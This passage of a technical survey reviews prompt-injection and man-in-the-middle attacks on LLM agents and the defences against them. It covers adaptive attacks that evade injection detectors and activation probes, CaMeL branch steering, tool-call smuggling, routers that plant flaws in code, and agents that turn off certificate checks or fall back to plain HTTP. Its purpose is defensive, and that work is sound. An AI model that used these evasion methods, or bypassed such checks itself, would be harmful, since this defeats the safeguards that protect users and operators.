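| Detector | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Attempts needed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72.2% |
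| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 58.8% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 57.7% |

PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. PromptGuard barely affected the agent's work, but it did little to reduce even the standard attack. MELON runs the agent twice, and an attacker who knew this could write text that took effect only in the first run. Combining detectors didn't solve the problem either.

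Human attackers did even better than the automated search. More than 500 people entered a competition to break the defences. In the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

An attacker can also adapt to an activation probe. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), researchers with full access to a small open model searched for extra text that would hide an injection from the probe. At a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, the share of attacks the probe caught fell from 100% to 47.5%. The same text barely affected a separate classifier, which caught 62.5% before and 60.0% after. Using both detectors would have helped against this attack, although an attacker could have optimised the text against both.

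Newer agents resist fixed attacks well but have trouble with adaptive ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 browsing tasks. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any of the seven agents. After adaptation, the rate was 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% for GPT-5.5, and between 78.8% and 95.4% for the other five. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded on 40.6% of tasks when they only had to change the agent's answer, but on 7.9% when they had to change something in an application. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), groups of attacking agents that shared notes found working injections against even the most resistant models.

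Attackers can also adapt to defenses that check an agent's actions instead of the text it reads. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested DeAction, which compares proposed actions with the user's task. When attackers adapted their pages to DeAction, the attacks' success rate rose from 60.9% to 88.3% with an agent that operates a whole computer, and from 70.4% to 74.1% with one that operates only a browser.

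A man in the middle can practise on a private copy of the agent, and several of these classifiers are free to download. The adaptive results are therefore the better guide to what a prepared attacker could achieve, even though an attacker rarely gets dozens of chances at one live workflow and each flagged attempt could alert the operator. The results for fixed attacks are more relevant to an attacker who reuses old text without testing it.

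### Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted text

Some designs assume that the model will sometimes believe the attacker's text, and prevent that text from adding new steps. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it with ways to verify a plan before it runs, explains how CaMeL divides the work:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to use and in what order.
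2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This model can't use tools or send instructions to the planner.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from, and a policy decides whether a tool may use it.

In the supplier task, the program would fetch three price lists, extract a price from each and draft an order to the cheapest supplier. The notice on supplier C's page couldn't make the agent send out account records, because the finished program has no such step. The false price would still make the program choose C, because C's price is supposed to come from C's page and the policy would allow it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among paths that the plan already contains.

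Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together, even when each agent follows CaMeL's rules. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database couldn't change the plan of the agent that read it, or the coordinator's plan. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to an outside address.

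Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and data between agents separately. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. These were standard attacks, and one model resisted all of them without any protection. The zero success rate is therefore less persuasive than the design, which keeps untrusted text away from every planner.

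CaMeL's effect on performance depends heavily on the task. On 112 industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, partly because the planner has to write a program.

Zhang and colleagues measured a far greater loss. The table gives their averages for five models.

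| Defence | What it does | Attack succeeds | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT, filter only | Removes suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full version | Also checks calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| ARGUS | Requires evidence for actions that change something | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tools and their arguments | 15.4% | 74.9% |
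| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and tracks where values came from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL had the lowest attack rate, but it left the agent unable to do most of the work. The two studies set it up differently. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off its data policies and tested only whether attackers could change the plan. Zhang's team required important values, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields, and many of their tasks needed values that the agent could learn only during the task. CaMeL is therefore much better suited to tasks whose steps are known in advance than to open-ended ones.

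Like ROPE, CaMeL relies on knowing where each value came from, so it labels a value forged by a man in the middle as coming from the real source. An attacker on the connection between the planning model and the interpreter could also rewrite the plan, which is a program, before it runs.

### Limits on permissions and destinations

An operator can restrict which tools an agent uses, which values it passes to them and where it sends data. In Progent, a language model writes these restrictions as rules for each task, and software enforces them. ClawGuard, another system Han describes, sets its limits from the user's request before the agent reads any tool results.

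According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the developers of Progent, a rule-based defence, found that adaptive attacks on it succeeded only about 0.5–4.2% of the time. Zhang's team measured 15.4%, hardly better than no defence. The results probably differ because the attackers had different goals. Progent's developers used AgentDojo, where the attacker usually wants a separate action that a rule can forbid. In the newer tests, the attacker wanted a wrong value in a permitted action, and Progent blocked only 8 of 116 such calls. Its rules also stopped legitimate work, lowering the task completion rate by about 20 percentage points.

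Limits on destinations have a similar weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it hide confidential data in a plausible message. The policy gate in the router survey also failed when the attacker used an approved domain.

An allow-list of domains needs to require a verified HTTPS connection as well as an approved name, because a man in the middle controls the network that connects the name to a machine. If the agent uploads a file to an approved site over plain HTTP, or ignores a bad certificate, the attacker can read the file even though the agent followed the allow-list.

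### Human confirmation of irreversible actions

Operators can require a person's approval before the agent sends money, deletes data or publishes something. Approval is most useful for actions that can't be undone.

None of these studies isolates the burden of human confirmation, but a hypothetical example illustrates it. If an agent issues 200 refunds a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approvals would take a person 100 minutes a day. If an attacker caused 1 refund in 10,000, that person would see one bad request every 50 days on average, which would make it hard to stay attentive. Requiring approval only for unusually large or repeated refunds would save time, but an attacker who knew the limit could stay below it.

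How well confirmation works also depends on what the person sees. A request to approve a refund of $1,074.99 to a known customer looks reasonable. The request would be more useful if it also showed that the order record allowed only $899.99. If the attacker could have changed the record too, the person would need to check it over a separate connection.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a design that combines human approval, fixed rules and tracking of untrusted data. In its simulation, an attacker with 25 attempts always defeated filters and warnings in the prompt, and the average worst harm was 6.69 on a scale of 0 to 10. The combined design reduced this to 0.23. But the simulation assumed that filters weaken with repeated attempts, which makes the comparison less favourable to filters.

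### Calls changed after the model has written them

Text classifiers and activation probes can't catch a tool call that an attacker rewrites in the model's reply, because they examine what goes into the model. Unless the model's provider signs the reply, only a check between the reply and the tool can stop the call. In SIDEL, even the best models used to review calls let through nearly half of the better-disguised ones.

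Many published success rates don't show how well an agent would withstand this attack. Han records separately whether the model recognises an attack and whether software blocks the resulting action, because a single figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Only the software can help against a rewritten call, so an agent whose good score comes from a cautious model may have no protection.

The closest test in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* assumed that the attacker had taken over the model. Without a defence, every attack succeeded and caused the maximum harm. With the combined design, 23.1% of attacks still succeeded, but none led to a severe action, and the average worst harm was 0.69 out of 10. Fixed limits can therefore keep the damage small even if the system doesn't detect every attack.

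Even a correct check can fail if it parses a tool call differently from the program that executes it. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) calls this tool-call smuggling. A tool call travels as structured text, and several programs may interpret it on the way. The format leaves some parsing choices to each program, so an attacker can write one message that the check and the tool parse as two different calls.

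The researchers compared 11 such programs in real use and found that 43 of the 55 pairs disagreed on at least some test messages. In one attack, a user wanted to cancel an airline reservation. The check read the user's reservation number and approved the call, but the tool cancelled another customer's reservation. The log recorded only the approved cancellation. Both programs worked as documented, so testing either one alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. A person who approves calls faces the same risk if the screen shows the check's reading.

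The airline attack requires the attacker to be able to rewrite the message, for example from a compromised gateway. The researchers fed the altered messages directly to the check, so they didn't measure how often an attacker could get that access. Planted text was less effective because none of the ten models tested reproduced the necessary structure in the call itself, although models often copied it into a text field that some tools interpret later.

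Operators can prevent the mismatch by interpreting each call only once. The check keeps only the fields that the tool's approved description allows, then passes that same interpreted call to the tool. If the call crosses a network, the check seals it so that the tool can detect any change. This method stopped every attack the researchers built, including all 7,412 of their crafted messages. It ensures that the tool runs the call that the check approved, but the check still has to detect harmful calls. An attacker who rewrites a model's reply can choose a harmful call that looks like part of the task.

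## Which defences keep the channel itself intact?

Sealing a tool call protects it only between the check and the tool. Operators can also protect the longer connections that carry text to and from the agent, so that a man in the middle can't change the text. The simplest measure is to allow only HTTPS, and the others deal with attacks that HTTPS doesn't prevent.

### HTTPS with no fallback

Telling the model to use HTTPS is a weak safeguard. An agent may switch to HTTP when HTTPS fails, as the one in the sealed laboratory did, so the rule belongs in software that the agent can't change. For example, an operator can run the agent in a container that can reach only a forwarding proxy outside it. If the agent requests an "http" address, the proxy fetches the page over HTTPS instead, and refuses if the site doesn't offer it. It also refuses redirects to HTTP. Traffic from any other tool the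 model tries has to go through the same proxy. Blocking port 80, which plain HTTP normally uses, is easier but less thorough, because a server can offer HTTP on any port.

The server can't enforce this rule for the agent. Velida's sample code for cooperating agents rejects any request that doesn't arrive over HTTPS, but in SSL stripping the server still receives a normal HTTPS request. The check still helps find mistakes, because a client wrongly set to HTTP will fail in normal use and someone can fix it. Osaurus' *Secure Channel*, the documentation for a product that runs agents, describes a similar "no downgrade" rule for plaintext requests from other machines.

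An HTTPS-only rule stops SSL stripping and any other tampering with plain HTTP pages. It also blocks old websites and internal tools that have no certificate, so an operator may need a short list of exceptions. It doesn't stop an attacker who presents a false certificate to a client that accepts it.

### Stopping when a certificate check fails

When a certificate check fails, the harness could end the request and tell the user instead of letting the model work around the error. This is difficult to enforce on an agent that can run commands, since the agent can turn off the check. A network filter that only relays the connection can't detect this, because TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate.

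A proxy can enforce certificate verification if it ends the agent's connection and opens its own HTTPS connection to the website. It verifies the website's certificate, then passes the page to the agent over a separate connection. If the agent turns off verification, only the agent's connection to the proxy loses protection, so that connection should stay inside one machine or a protected network. If it crosses a hotel's Wi-Fi, an attacker there can exploit the missing check.

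Many companies already run proxies like this to inspect their employees' traffic. If a container lacks the company's certificate, as one did in the sealed laboratory, its HTTPS requests fail, and an agent that stops at every failure can't do any web work there. But this fault appears on the first request, and operators can prevent it by adding the certificate to the container image.

Occasional faults on outside websites are harder to eliminate. If 1 request in 200 met a certificate error not caused by an attack, a workflow of 60 requests would meet at least one about 26% of the time (1 − 0.995⁶⁰). Ending only the failed request and letting the agent look for another source would allow many of those workflows to finish.

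An inspecting proxy also creates a single point of failure. If it doesn't verify the certificates of the sites it connects to, none of the agents behind it can detect a man in the middle. Coder's proxy had a similar fault on its connection to the company's server.

Strict certificate checking would have rejected the self-signed certificates in Nußer's tests, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has obtained a valid certificate for the site's name, for example from a compromised certificate authority.

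### Certificates on both sides, and pinning

In ordinary HTTPS, only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client does too, and the server refuses clients it doesn't recognise. In its first guideline for ASI07, as Velida quotes it, OWASP recommends "per-agent credentials and mutual authentication". In Snyk's scenario, these measures would have exposed the engineer's machine when it posed as the coordinator, because it had no certificate for that role. AWS advises customers to issue agents' certificates from a private authority, automate their renewal and require mutual TLS on every connection between agents.

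Mutual TLS limits the damage even if a client wrongly accepts an attacker's server. The client signs a record of the handshake, and the attacker can't reuse that signature to log in to the real server as the client because it is valid only for the original connection. But the attacker can still send the client invented replies, so mutual TLS protects the server's data better than it protects the agent from false text.

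Pinning protects against fraudulent but valid certificates. The client stores the expected certificate or key for a server and rejects any other, even one issued by a trusted authority. Velida's sample code compares the server's certificate with a stored fingerprint. Velida notes that a real system would also need to automate replacement and accept both the old and new certificates during the changeover. Otherwise, the client treats a routine renewal as an attack and drops the connection. It also drops the connection when a company's proxy inspects traffic, because the proxy substitutes its own certificate.

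Both measures work for connections that an operator can set up in advance, such as those to a company's own MCP servers or a partner's agent. They can't cover the open web, where public sites rarely ask for client certificates and the agent chooses which addresses to visit during the task.

### Refusing old protocol versions

*Insecure Inter-Agent Communication Vulnerability in LLM*, a summary of ASI07 by the training company SecureFlag, says both sides should require the protocol versions and capabilities they expect and reject anything unknown or ambiguous. An operator can do part of this by pinning an MCP client to the current version or turning off version 0.3 on an A2A server. Velida's sample code rejects any request with a missing or unlisted version header.

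This adds less protection than the other measures, because an attacker who can force an old version on an unprotected connection can also rewrite tool results directly. It mainly removes the extra weaknesses of older versions and stops a forged downgrade from persisting after the attack ends. It also cuts off access to servers that haven't been updated.

### Signing each message

The check values in TLS protect a message only until the connection ends, but a digital signature can stay with the message through queues and load balancers. AWS describes how a queue can carry the signature beside the encrypted message so the receiving agent can verify it on arrival. It also recommends separate keys for different groups of agents, which limits the harm if one key leaks.

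OWASP's guidelines ask developers to sign messages, to "hash both payload and context", and to add timestamps, session identifiers and nonces (numbers used only once). Suppose a coordinating agent tells a purchasing agent to order gloves from supplier B for £1,125. A full version of the scheme would work as follows:

1. The coordinator's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the order. It computes a second hash of the context, such as the user's request and the steps so far.
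2. It adds the time, a nonce and the names of the sender and recipient, and signs everything with the coordinator's private key.
3. The purchasing agent's software verifies the signature with the coordinator's public key, which it obtained in advance.
4. It computes the two hashes again, from the order it received and its own record of the task, and compares them with the signed ones.
5. It checks that the time is recent and the nonce is new, then stores the nonce.

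| What the attacker does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Changes £1,125 to £11,250 | The hash of the order doesn't match |
| Changes the amount and its hash | The signature is invalid |
| Moves the order to another task | The hash of the context doesn't match |
| Sends the same order again the next day | The timestamp is too old |
| Sends the same order again within a minute | The receiver has already stored the nonce |
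| Deletes the signature | A rule that rejects unsigned messages |
| Drops the message | Nothing in the signature, but the reply never comes |

The signature has to cover every field the receiver relies on. In Velida's sample code, it covers the hashes of the payload and context but not the timestamp or nonce. An attacker could therefore capture a genuine message, give it a new timestamp and nonce, and send it again. The signature would still be valid, and the replay check would accept the message as new. The code is for a hypothetical system, but it shows how a design can include every item on OWASP's list and still fail to stop a replay attack.

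The context hash can also cause a genuine message to fail if one agent has summarised its history, because both agents need exactly the same record. Hashing only the user's request and a task number would be more reliable, but it would no longer detect changes to the intermediate steps.

Signatures help only if receivers require them. Louck and colleagues found that ACP's optional signatures left messages open to tampering, so they recommended requiring integrity checks on every message.

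### When an intermediary has to decrypt the traffic

TLS can't stop an API router from changing messages, because each encrypted connection ends at the router. Zhang describes the same problem with message brokers and with orchestrators that pass work between agents.

Agents can encrypt their messages to each other so that any relay between them handles only ciphertext. Microsoft offers a toolkit that adapts the Signal messaging app's protocol and encrypts each message with a single-use key. The open-source project AGNTCY (2026) also encrypts messages in SLIM, which carries A2A traffic and uses an encryption standard designed for group messaging.

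Full encryption is harder with a model router, because the router must read at least the name of the requested model to send the request to the right provider, and that provider has to take part in the encryption.

Ordinary checks on the agent's work are a poor substitute for protecting the channel. Luo and colleagues had a router insert security flaws into a model's code. On APPS, a set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the attacker's change. In one case, while Claude Code was repairing Django, a framework for building websites, the router changed one line so that the software no longer neutralised untrusted text before displaying it. All the tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

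### Replies signed by the model provider

Luo and colleagues propose a scheme called sign-c. A gateway next to the model signs each reply, and a small program next to the agent, the shim, verifies it before the agent can act. The gateway signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩,

where *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn, *q* is the agent's request, *c* contains the model's tool calls and *H* is a hash function. Honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing, which would break a signature over the raw text. The function κ therefore puts the tool calls into a standard form first.

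Suppose the model in the supplier task returns a call to save a draft order to supplier B, and the router changes the supplier. The shim computes *H*(κ(*c*)) from the altered call, gets a different value and discards the reply. An old reply fails because its turn number is wrong. The shim signs requests in the same way, so the gateway rejects any request that the router changed on its way to the model.

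The router might delete the signature. To prevent this, the shim stores in advance the provider's key and a rule that replies on this route must be signed. It can fetch both directly from the provider over HTTPS. If all its traffic goes through the router, the key and the rule have to come with the shim, as the HSTS preload list comes with a browser. The router can still block a reply, but the user will notice.

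In tests on AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, the router's attack succeeded 74.6% of the time without the defence and never with it. The agent completed 80.9% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 87.2% without an attack, probably because a rejected reply can interrupt a task. Signing and checking added about 3 milliseconds to a typical model call of 17.8 seconds. The shim rejected none of 694 genuine replies.

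In those genuine replies, only the field order and spacing had changed. Luo and colleagues didn't test routers that reassemble a streamed reply or translate it from one provider's format to another's, and those changes may cause false rejections. The scheme also leaves the model's prose unsigned, so a router could leave the order to supplier B intact but rewrite the final report to the user, for example to recommend approving a different supplier.

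Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes signing the complete reply. For streamed replies, each piece extends a chain of hashes,

chainᵢ = *H*(chainᵢ₋₁ ∥ *H*ᵢ),

where *H*ᵢ is the hash of piece *i* together with its position. Removing, changing or reordering any piece changes the final value, which the provider signs. Trusted intermediaries can still edit a reply if they add a signed receipt for the change. A client can also mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error. A dishonest router would ignore that request, so the client also has to refuse unsigned replies itself.

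No major model provider appears to sign its replies in this way yet. Luo and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that providers attached nothing a client could use to verify where a reply came from. *VeriRouter*, an October 2026 proposal that would also let clients check how a router chose the model, assumes that providers will register keys and sign their replies. In November, Wu and colleagues noted that their tests, which used current public interfaces, couldn't authenticate the model or the path a reply had taken. At least one open-source gateway signs hashes of replies, but a gateway's signature can't show that the gateway received the same text from the provider.

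### Routers sealed in attested hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (June 2026) presents AEGIS, a router that works without help from the model provider. Only the code that carries requests and replies can read them. That code runs in an enclave, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from the operator's other software. Logins, billing and the choice of account stay outside the enclave.

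The hardware can sign a statement of which program the enclave is running, in the form of a hash called a measurement. AEGIS uses it like this:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code and records the release in a public log.
2. The client reviews the code, builds the program from it and stores the resulting measurement.
3. At the start of a session, a small program beside the agent, the sidecar, sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns a hardware-signed statement containing that number, its measurement and a hash of its TLS certificate.
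4. If everything matches, the sidecar sends the agent's request. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
5. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to one of the provider addresses built into its code, and returns the reply unchanged.

The sidecar also protects the connection between agent and router. It runs its check outside the agent and accepts only the certificate in the signed statement, so a man in the middle can't substitute another. The agent's container would still need network rules to prevent the agent from bypassing the sidecar.

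In tests, four attacks succeeded on an ordinary router but failed against AEGIS: rewriting a tool call, substituting a software package, attacking only under chosen conditions, and searching the traffic for secrets. For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, of which 3.7 came from forwarding that an ordinary router would also do. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 for 4 MB. Agents that resend the whole conversation at every step will have these longer delays in long tasks, but they are still small next to a model call that takes a second or more.

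AEGIS protects each piece of a streamed reply as it arrives. Some agents act on a tool call before the reply is complete, so a signature at the end would come too late to stop them.

Users still have to trust several things:

- **The review of the code.** The sealed part has only 851 lines, which makes a review practical. In a trial with ten planted faults, one coding agent found all ten and another found eight.
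- **The hardware.** Researchers have broken other enclaves by observing their timing or memory use, and AEGIS doesn't defend against such attacks.
- **Public certificate authorities.** The enclave checks the provider's certificate but doesn't pin it, because a routine key change would then stop all requests until the operator rebuilt the enclave and published a new measurement. A compromised authority could therefore help an attacker impersonate the provider.
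- **The operator's view of sizes and timing.** The operator can't read a reply but can see the size of each encrypted piece, which may be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

Signing requires the provider's cooperation, and sealing requires the router operator's. A dishonest operator has no reason to seal its router, so sealing helps only users who refuse unsealed ones. Unlike a signature alone, sealing also keeps prompts private from the operator.

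### What the agent protocols provide

The table compares OWASP's main guidelines on the channel with MCP, A2A and the work of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

| OWASP guideline | MCP | A2A | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt, and authenticate both ends | HTTPS optional for tool calls, authentication recommended | HTTPS required in production, certificate validation recommended | TLS supports certificates on both sides |
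| Sign messages, with timestamps and nonces | Not required | Not required | RFC 9421 defines signatures, with an optional time and nonce |
| Refuse old versions | Clients may fall back | A missing version header means 0.3 | TLS 1.3 marks downgrades |
| Authenticate descriptions of tools and agents | No signature specified | Card signatures optional | Zhang's draft calls for work on agent identity |

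Developers can therefore follow most of OWASP's advice with existing tools, but MCP and A2A leave much of it up to them. RFC 9421, a general standard for signing HTTP messages, doesn't solve the router problem by itself. According to Luo and colleagues, harmless changes that routers make to tool calls would invalidate its signatures, and a router could also delete the signatures. Zhang's draft calls for mandatory signing of agents' messages and context but doesn't define a format. The draft was an individual submission, never a standard, and it expired in July 2026.

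Zheng and Zhang tested the protocols more formally with a tool called AgentConform. They turned each specification's rules into a mathematical model and used a program to search it for sequences of events that would break any of 11 security principles. Across five protocols, including MCP and A2A, they found 33 violations among the 55 combinations of protocol and principle.

Zheng and Zhang classify the 33 violations by whether the rule broken is mandatory in a specification, only recommended there, or one they added themselves. The MCP reference software breaks a mandatory rule by failing to sanitise tool output. A2A doesn't limit how far an agent may pass on its permissions, so the violation there is a gap in the design. They also ran 42 tests on working software and report that the tests confirmed violations, but they have withheld the details until developers can fix the faults.

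Linking protocols produced worse results. In five models of linked systems, 20 of 21 security rules failed. In one model, a bridge passes the output of an MCP tool to agents that use A2A, and an instruction hidden in that output leads an agent to hand over more permissions than it received. The models contain only two or three agents, and Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that some findings may come from how they translated the specifications.

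Signatures alone wouldn't prevent the failure at the bridge. The bridge is a legitimate sender, so it would sign the message that carries the hidden instruction, and the receiving agent would correctly find the signature valid.

### A valid signature on a harmful message

All these defences establish where a text came from and whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether it is safe to follow. Guan states that a signed reply may still be false and that a dishonest signer can sign anything, and *VeriRouter* does not guarantee that replies are safe or accurate.

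The same limit applies when an attacker has misled an uncompromised model. If the agent reads a false notice on supplier C's unprotected page and the model responds with a call to send out the account records, the provider will sign that call. The signature will be valid because the model did write the call. Signing replies therefore doesn't make up for an unprotected connection elsewhere in the workflow.

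Han points out that A2A lets any authenticated peer put any text into another agent's context. In Han's comparison, models were markedly better at recognising malicious text when content from other agents, tools and memory was labelled as untrusted. A harness that has verified a connection could add the confirmed source to the label while still marking the text as untrusted. Labelling a page "trusted" because its certificate is valid might make a model more likely to follow instructions that someone had planted on the site.
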